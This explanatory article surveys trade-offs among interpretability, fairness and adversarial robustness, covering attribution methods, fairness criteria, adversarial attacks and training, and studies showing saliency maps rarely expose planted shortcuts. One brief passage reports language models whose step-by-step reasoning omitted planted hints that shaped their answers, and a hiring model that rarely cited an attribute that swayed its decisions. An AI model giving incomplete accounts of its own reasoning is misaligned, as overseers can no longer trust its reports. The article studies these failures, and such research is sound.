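# Trade-offs and synergies between interpretability, fairness and adversarial robustness in machine learning

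## What interpretability, fairness and adversarial robustness mean and how they are measured

Interpretability, fairness and adversarial robustness are properties that people want from a machine-learning model in addition to accuracy. Such a model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training procedure adjusts until the function gives roughly the right answers on a set of examples, such as a bank's past loans or a hospital's past X-rays. The model is interpretable to the extent that people can find out what its outputs depend on. It is fair, in the sense used here, when its decisions and mistakes do not fall unevenly on people according to a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender or religion on which decisions should not unfairly depend. It is adversarially robust when nobody can overturn its output with a small, deliberately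 chosen change to the input.

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another, observe that researchers have mostly studied such requirements in isolation, although in practice a model has to meet them together. A toy model is enough to show why they interact. Suppose a bank computes

score = 2 × income + 1 × postcode

and approves anyone who scores above 0. Both inputs are on a scale where 0 is the average applicant, and the postcode value is some rating of the neighbourhood. An applicant with income 0.3 and postcode 0.2 scores 0.8 and gets the loan.

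### Explaining a prediction

The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, according to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). A deep neural network may have millions of weights, and reading them doesn't show a person how the network makes a prediction. The usual substitute is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction. For an image, the features are pixels, and a feature attribution displayed as a picture is called a saliency map.

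The simplest feature attribution is the input gradient: for each feature, the rate at which the model's score changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. For the loan model it is (2, 1) for every applicant, so a third of the weight is on postcode. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the linear case to motivate saliency maps for images. In a linear model, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is approximately linear near any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient, which one backward pass computes. For a colour image, the paper takes the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels and displays the results as a map.

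The weakness of the gradient is that it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the output is 1, entirely because of x, and yet the gradient is 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (a black image, say), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

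IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

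SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, comes from game theory. It treats the features as players who jointly produce the prediction and divides the result by Shapley values. Start with no features known, so that the best guess is the model's average output. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much each one moves the expected output, and average over every possible order of revealing them. With M features, and f(S) for the expected output when only the features in S are known, feature i receives

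φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets that leave out i. Computing this exactly is impractical for most models, so software estimates it, commonly on the assumption that the features are independent of one another. For a linear model that assumption reduces the formula to the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The loan applicant gets 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for income and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for postcode. Integrated Gradients with the average applicant as baseline gives the same figures. So postcode has a third of the weight in the model and a quarter of the credit for this applicant's score, and both statements are correct.

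The methods can also produce conflicting attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path, while the Shapley calculation splits the output equally between x₁ and x₂. They concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms have been used to prove that Integrated Gradients is the only acceptable method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. An attribution is an answer to a particular question about the model, so readers need to know that question before they can judge whether the answer is wrong.

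### Scoring an explanation

The most important quality of an explanation is fidelity (many papers call it "faithfulness"), which is how accurately it reflects what the model uses. The usual test is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure the change in the model's output. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. For the loan applicant, removing a feature means setting it to its average of 0. If the explanation ranks income first, the score drops by 0.6 after one removal and by 0.8 in total after two. If it ranks postcode first, the drops are 0.2 and 0.8. A common summary measure divides the sum of the drops by the number of removals plus one, which gives 0.47 for the first explanation and 0.33 for the second.

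Removal tests are harder to apply to images, because a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the network's score may fall for that reason alone. ROAD, a removal test, addresses this problem by replacing each removed pixel with a noisy estimate instead of a blank. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses ROAD to measure fidelity and scores stability and sparsity separately.

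Stability comes in two forms. Input-side stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Bhusal and colleagues add random noise to an image, check that the predicted class has not moved, and compare the two saliency maps with a standard index of structural similarity, on which higher is better. Output-side stability sets the change in the explanation against the change in the model's raw output scores, or logits. The measure is relative output stability, from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. For an input x with explanation e(x) and logits h(x), it is the largest value, over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class, of

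‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ ÷ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

with a small floor under the denominator to prevent division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues had a good reason to include the model in the formula, because a network can process two similar inputs with the same label quite differently, and a faithful explanation should then differ between them. But the ratio also rises when the model's response changes less. If an explanation changes by 10% while the logits move by 0.5, the value is 0.2. If another model's logits move by only 0.1 for the same 10% change, the value is 1.0, and the second model looks five times worse although its explanation changed by the same amount. A method that produced the same picture for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless, so stability of either form does not imply fidelity.

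Sparsity is how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Bhusal and colleagues measure it with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is 0 when all features have equal attribution and approaches 1 when one feature among many has all of it. People tend to find sparse explanations easier to read, but the index is calculated from the explanation alone, so it can't show whether the explanation is right.

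### Fairness criteria

The loan model can treat groups differently even though it has no input for race or gender. If two groups of equal size have the same average income but their average postcode values differ by 0.5, their mean scores differ by 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call leaving out the sensitive attribute "fairness through unawareness" and judge it ineffective because other features often encode that attribute.

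Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.25 for one group and −0.25 for the other. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 0, it approves about 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, so it fails the criterion badly. Hardt and colleagues repeat two older objections to demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other in equal proportions. Second, if the groups differ in how often they repay, the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor.

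They proposed equalized odds as the alternative. Among people who would in fact repay, the model must approve the same share of each group (equal true positive rates), and the same must hold among people who would default (equal false positive rates). In symbols, with decision Ŷ, true outcome Y and group A,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, measure violations by the larger of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. If a bank approves 80% of good payers in one group and 70% in the other, and 30% of defaulters in the first group and 25% in the second, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the equalized odds gap is 0.10. This figure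 cannot be calculated from the loan model's weights without data on who repaid. When repayment rates differ between the groups, a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its decisions carry no information about repayment.

Both criteria concern groups, whereas individual unfairness is how far a prediction moves when only the social group named in the input is swapped, for instance when "Muslim" replaces "Christian" in an otherwise identical sentence. The measure suits text, which often names the group. It is much less useful for the loan model, whose input names no group. With nothing to swap, individual unfairness is exactly 0, even though the gap in mean scores is 0.5. Anderson and Visweswaran describe a related but broader causal idea, counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether a person would have fared differently as a member of another group. The person's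 postcode might also have been different in that case.

Hardt and colleagues call criteria like equalized odds "oblivious" because they depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership, not on which features produced the decision. Feature attributions have the opposite limitation. Group membership is not an input to the loan model, so no attribution can give it any credit, and the explanation does not reveal the disparity in approval rates between groups. An auditor who used only one of these measures could easily pass a model that fails the other.

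### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The limit is called the attack budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 may shift every feature by up to 0.3. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change, so a larger shift in one feature leaves less room to shift the others. The two measures differ greatly for images. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), each image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values. An ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 (about 0.012) therefore allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 4.6.

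Suppose an attacker targets the applicant who scored 0.8. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attacker lowers both features by 0.3 and the score falls by 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, to −0.1, so the bank refuses the loan. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the attacker reduces the score most by lowering the features in proportion to their weights, income by 0.27 and postcode by 0.13. The score falls by 0.3 × √(2² + 1²) = 0.3 × √5 = 0.67, to 0.13, and the applicant still gets the loan.

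In both cases the damage is ε times the dual norm of the weights, a measure of their size that depends on the attacker's norm. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives its standard definition as the largest value of δ·w over all changes δ of size at most 1 in the attacker's norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute weights (here 3), and the dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself (here √5).

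*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each input by at most ε, can move the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. The paper's attack on networks, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to move every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A saliency map also displays a gradient with respect to the input, though it may be the gradient of a different output, such as a class score.

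Adversarial training is the standard defence, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe it as the de facto approach. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L (the penalty for wrong answers) small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with a min-max problem:

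minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all changes δ within the budget.

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst permitted change to each example. It usually does this by projected gradient descent, which takes small steps along the gradient and brings the result back within the budget after each one. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to do well on those worst cases. Mądry and colleagues used this method to train models that, under their strongest attacks, were over 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

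Searching for the worst case is essential. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one kind of digit classifier on attacked images and cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. A saliency map that is stable under random noise, the usual test of input-side stability, may therefore still change under a deliberate attack.

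For a linear model, the worst case can be computed from a formula, without a search. In Feng and Paudice's ℓ∞ version for logistic regression, the worst-case loss on each example is the ordinary loss after subtracting ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights from the example's margin. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large weights, and the gradient explanation displays these same weights.

### One set of weights, and what a changed explanation shows

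The weights (2, 1) are the gradient explanation. Their product with the difference in group averages is the gap in mean scores, and their dual norm gives the adversarial vulnerability. Changing the weights to improve one property also changes the other two, though not always for the worse.

Suppose the bank drops postcode and scores applicants on 2 × income alone, which closes the gap between the groups. The best way to compare the two models' robustness is by the smallest budget that reverses a decision, which is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, because multiplying all the weights by ten would make the damage look ten times larger without changing any decision. For the applicant with income 0.3 and postcode 0.2, the original model's decision reverses at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.27 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 ÷ √5 = 0.36. The income-only model's decision reverses at 0.30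 under either norm, so the fairer model is slightly harder to attack in ℓ∞ and slightly easier in ℓ2. For an applicant with the same income and a postcode value of −0.2, it is harder to attack in both. Even with two features, whether fairness helps robustness depends on the attacker and the applicant.

The explanation has also changed, from (2, 1) to (2, 0), but this shouldn't be counted as damage, because it correctly shows that the new model ignores postcode. If the bank had kept the original model and given applicants the explanation (2, 0), that explanation would have been false. Ferry and colleagues cite work in which researchers did produce fair-looking explanations for an unfair model.

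A changed explanation may accurately describe a changed model, so change alone does not show that fidelity was lost. Anderson and Visweswaran find that a fairness constraint can reorder the features in a SHAP ranking, and Bhusal and colleagues find that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser. Showing that the explanations got worse in either case requires testing each explanation against its own model.

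Such tests are not conclusive. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of distinguished between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and artefacts of disturbing the data. Scores are also hard to compare between models. Doubling the loan model's weights to (4, 2) leaves every decision and the ranking of the features unchanged, but the removal score computed earlier for the correct ranking rises from 0.47 to 0.93. When a retrained model scores higher on a removal test, its explanations may have become more accurate, or its output may just fall faster when features are removed.

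## Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected hospital tag in X-rays

Many practitioners expect an explanation to show when a model has learned a shortcut. The best-known support for this belief is a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built this flawed classifier and exposed the flaw with LIME, a feature attribution method that alters parts of an input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results.

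They trained the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then 27 graduate students looked at ten predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The effect was large, but the conditions made the shortcut easy to spot. The snow was in plain view, the two wrong predictions were a husky on snow and a wolf without it, and 12 students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. Someone who checks a real model doesn't know whether there is a shortcut or what it is, and the available images may not contain it.

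### Models with a planted fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a test for this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays but doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The tag is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but has no bearing on the disease.

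The researchers needed models whose faults they already knew. They trained models to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They planted a signal (a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the pre-puberty hand X-rays. After training, they added the signal to images that the model had not assigned to that class and counted how often the prediction switched to it. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if the rate was below 10% for every signal and every class.

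They then computed saliency maps by four methods. Two were the input gradient and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backprop discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network. The researchers compared maps by structural similarity, reading 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

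- **Known-signal detection** compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights the signal alone. A high value means that the method can confirm a suspicion.
- **Cause for concern** compares the spurious model's map of a clean image with a normal model's map of the same image. Despite the name, a high value is bad news, because the faulty model's map looks like a sound one's.
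- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of an image that contains the signal. A high value means that a model which ignores the tag gets much the same map as a model which depends on it.

For the hand X-rays, the average results were as follows.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
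| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

A user who already suspects the tag can get some confirmation from these maps. Detection of the tag was weaker on the knee X-rays (0.47 to 0.76) than on the dog images (0.71 to 0.88). For the blur, detection never rose above 0.35 on any dataset, so even a user who suspected it would learn little from the maps.

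A map that highlights the tag is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model depends on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues took maps of tagged images from normal models and from models that did depend on the tag, and measured how closely each matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for tag-dependent ones. With Integrated Gradients, the scores were 0.77 and 0.79. Seeing the tag highlighted in one of these maps would therefore give almost no evidence about which kind of model produced it. The difference was clearer on hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.46 for normal models and 0.67 for tag-dependent ones.

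### Why clean images give no warning

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, because a spurious model's explanations of clean images are much like a normal model's. Their results support this well for Guided Backprop, whose cause-for-concern values for the tag range from 0.64 to 0.75. For the other three methods the values lie between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly "weak" similarity on the paper's own scale, so those maps do differ. It is doubtful, though, that the difference would alert anyone. Two normal networks trained from different random starts might also produce maps that differ this much, and the results tables lack that comparison. The engineer also has only one model, with no normal model to compare it with.

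A more basic reason for the failure is that explanations of untagged X-rays may not show that the model relies on the tag. This is clearest for Integrated Gradients, whose baseline in this experiment was usually a black image. If the spot where the tag would go is black in an untagged X-ray, it matches the baseline, so its attribution is 0 however heavily the model relies on the tag. The plain gradient can be nonzero there, but it measures the response to slightly brightening single pixels, which may be very different from the response to a row of white letters. To see the tag in a map, the engineer has to pick a tagged image and request the explanation for the class that goes with the tag, by which point she already more or less suspects it.

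The two other kinds of explanation in the study also depend on a good guess. TCAV, a concept activation method, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the spurious signals, TCAV picked up the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. ACE, a variant that cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, did not reliably remove the need for a guess, because its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

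Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a tagged test image, it ranks tagged training images highly, which would be a strong clue, but again somebody has to choose the tagged test image. The ranking can even mislead, because spurious models did better than normal ones on a common check of whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image.

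### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that received a warning about possible spurious signals or a group that did not. The median ratings were:

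| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the three methods led people to reject the spurious model. All three lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and such ratings seem unlikely to keep a faulty model out of a hospital. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the spurious model's rating, whereas training point ranking made people more cautious about both models.

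When participants were warned that there might be a signal, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV. It stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad maps. So whether a signal is known matters for people as well as for similarity scores, but the warning was not enough to make the saliency maps useful.

### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the evaluation was at fault. Their criticism of the similarity measures is sound, because artificial saliency maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, against 1.000 for perfect maps. Small differences in the figures above therefore can't be used as evidence for or against the explanation methods.

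Their alternative uses a neural network classifier in place of the user. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated images of shapes. They then trained this network on explanations from 70 models of each kind to recognise which kind of model an explanation came from. The score is the network's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so 0.5 means guessing.

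The scores were often far above 0.5, even for images without the signal. On a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, Integrated Gradients maps gave an accuracy of 1.00 for a planted square, including on clean images from classes unrelated to the square. On a dataset of flat shapes, the accuracy was 0.59 for clean images from unrelated classes and 0.84 for clean images from the class paired with the square.

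This disproves a strong reading of the 2022 result, that explanations of clean images contain no trace of the fault, but it doesn't answer the objection itself. The second network learned from 140 models that somebody had already sorted into spurious and normal, and the spurious ones all had the same planted signal. An engineer who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. The result would be much more persuasive if the classifier were trained on models with stripes and then tested on models with squares.

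It is also unclear what the second network detects. Cardozo and colleagues worked out that a perfect saliency map would score 0.49 on clean images from unrelated classes, because the planted signal plays no part in those predictions. The real maps scored 1.00 on such images, so they must differ in some way other than by pointing to the signal, perhaps through a side effect of training on altered images. Cardozo and colleagues concede that people often cannot see this information, and leave it to future methods to extract.

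### False alarms in newer tests

The evidence on false alarms has become much stronger since 2022. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, which made it a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. The first group of networks learned the shortcut, as their area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

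Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the network had learned from an informative or an uninformative watermark explained only 2% to 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge filter that has no access to the model. Reversing the numerical encoding of brightness leaves the picture and the accuracy essentially unchanged, but it led some of the methods to give the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

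Not all of this is strictly false. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared (0.87 against 0.90), so it had some influence on their outputs. But the user wants to know whether a network has learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, and these had not. The experiment is also relevant to unsuspected signals, because in the shortcut condition a missing watermark was as informative as a present one, yet the area where it would have appeared received only average importance.

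A highlighted hospital tag in an X-ray can easily lead to an overconfident conclusion about what a model relies on. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer's attention heads, which determine which patches of an image the network combines. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head focused on the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text. Painting over the text moved some of the head's attention to the lungs. But when they disabled this head in a diagnostic model, 4.9% of predictions changed for the affected images and 5.2% for the others (p = 0.340). Disabling three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7% of predictions, respectively.

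Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the shortcut survives because the model also stores the text in other components. The result fits equally well with a model whose diagnoses do not depend on the text. They first found the head in a network trained only on everyday images, which suggests that it is more likely a general detector of high contrast than a learned detector of hospital codes. The most direct check is to erase the text and see whether the diagnosis changes.

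Maps can also look reassuring when the model is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. They scored each explanation by how much it concentrated on the chest, since a map that highlights areas outside it should be a warning. Between 47% and 64% of one network's reported findings were wrong, depending on the hospital, yet fewer than 3% of its maps were less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map. Adding the explanation score to the model's own confidence never improved detection of errors in reported findings by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study tested whether maps reveal errors rather than shortcuts, but a user who hopes to notice a model "looking in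 the wrong place" relies on the same kind of signal.

Written explanations from language models have a similar problem. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted misleading hints in exam questions for 11 models. The models mentioned the hint in their step-by-step reasoning in 20.7% of trials. Telling them to look for hints raised this to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none.

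### Guessing the shortcut and testing the guess

As of late 2026, the position on saliency maps has therefore changed little since Adebayo and colleagues' work, except that there is more reason to distrust apparent confirmations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as still a significant challenge for interpretability methods in general. The more promising work on unknown signals changes the suspected feature and checks how the prediction responds, rather than starting from explanations. This automates the test that the 2022 experiment used to establish which models relied on spurious signals.

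In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to read training texts and propose surface patterns, each written as a small program that can check any text for the pattern. They use statistical tests to select the patterns associated with a label. Another language model then edits a pattern out of a text while preserving its meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes. This last step matters because a classifier may not use every pattern in the data. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns, and a related classifier, RoBERTa, used six.

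*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that make hiring, loan and admissions decisions. Its program proposes attributes after reading 30 inputs, creates paired versions of each application and looks for consistent differences in the decisions. It found effects from attributes that earlier manual audits had not covered, including Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formality of writing. One model invited candidates to interview 4 percentage points more often when the application indicated greater Spanish ability, and rarely cited this as a reason.

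These programs can only find features that a language model proposes, and they must be able to change one feature without altering the others. Proposing and changing features are both easier with text than with X-rays, where the shortcut might be a trait of the scanner that nobody has a name for. For images, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes finding spurious features automatically by tracing the relations between concepts inside a vision transformer, and illustrates the method with two classes, freight cars and hummingbirds. Auditors of hate speech classifiers have a simpler task, because they can list the sensitive words in advance.

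## Explanations and identity terms in hate speech classifiers

A hate speech classifier trained on real comments tends to react to words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" wherever they occur, because hateful comments often contain them. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) measured this on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained such words but no hate speech outside quotations. A classifier built on the language model BERT wrongly flagged 22% of them.

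Hate speech is by definition an attack on a group, so identity words can help a classifier recognize it, whereas a hospital tag in an X-ray has no bearing on arthritis. A classifier should treat "I can't stand Muslims" differently from "I can't stand Mondays". When Kennedy and colleagues deleted 25 identity words from all the texts, the share of articles wrongly flagged fell to 10%, but the classifier found only 60% of the real hate speech instead of 67% (with a spread of about 7 points between training runs). A classifier should therefore rely on identity words to some extent, and an attribution alone cannot show whether it relies on them too much.

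Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a large-scale test of what feature attributions can do here in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. Their main dataset was Civil Comments, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, with crowd workers' notes on which identities each comment mentions. It holds around 2 million comments from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Wang and colleagues repeated their tests on a second dataset, Jigsaw. They used comments from both datasets that name a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), and excluded those with slurs because a slur is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

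They trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and asked three larger language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) whether each comment was toxic. They also made debiased versions of each model, for example by training on copies of comments with the groups swapped or by adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes. They then explained the predictions with 16 variants of common attribution methods.

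### Reliance and unfairness in one sentence

Sensitive token reliance is the attribution that an explanation gives to the identity word in a text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If there are several identity words, the measure takes the attribution with the largest absolute value. Wang and colleagues compared it with individual unfairness, which they calculate as

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

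where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original text x, and the average runs over the versions x′ that name each of the other groups.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the comment "My Muslim neighbours complain about everything" a 0.70 probability of being toxic. The probability is 0.54 with "Christian" in place of "Muslim" and 0.62 with "Jewish". These two average 0.58, so individual unfairness is 0.12, or 12 on the 0-to-100 scale that the study uses for its results. Occlusion explains a prediction by masking a word and recording the change in the output. If masking "Muslim" lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.55, the sensitive token reliance is 0.15.

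The two numbers are close here, but they can differ. Another classifier might give a score of 0.70 whichever religion the comment names and 0.40 when the word is masked. Its reliance would be 0.30 and its individual unfairness would be 0. Naming any religion raises the score, but individual unfairness does not measure this because it only compares groups with one another.

### Finding biased predictions

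For each explanation method, Wang and colleagues computed the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness across many comments, separately for each group and predicted class, and averaged the absolute values. The table shows some of their results for race on Civil Comments. The last column gives scores from a removal test of fidelity, which here masks the top-ranked words; higher is better.

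| Explanation | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Removal test, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

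A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a gradient method scores each number separately. The labels "L2" and "mean" refer to two ways of combining these scores into one score for the token. Averaging lets positive and negative scores cancel, so 3 and −3 give 0, whereas their L2 norm is about 4.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the averaged versions to their dependence on getting the direction of each token's contribution right.

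They conclude that occlusion and the L2 versions detect biased predictions effectively. This is fair for BERT, where the best correlation accounts for roughly 44% of the variation in individual unfairness. For Qwen3-4B, the best correlation accounts for about 10%, so the scores can help decide which comments to check first but are not reliable for any single comment. The researchers also excluded models that reason in writing before they answer, because the attributions then fall mainly on the reasoning rather than the comment.

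Occlusion has some advantage in this test because masking an identity word is nearly the same experiment as replacing it. An auditor who has a list of identity words and can run the model could also swap the words directly. Explanations seem most useful where a swap produces an odd text. If "Christian" replaces "Muslim" in a comment about fasting for Ramadan, for example, the prediction may change because the comment no longer makes sense. The list doesn't have to be complete. Detection of gender bias hardly changed when the sensitive tokens were only the pronouns "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her" instead of 222 words for each gender.

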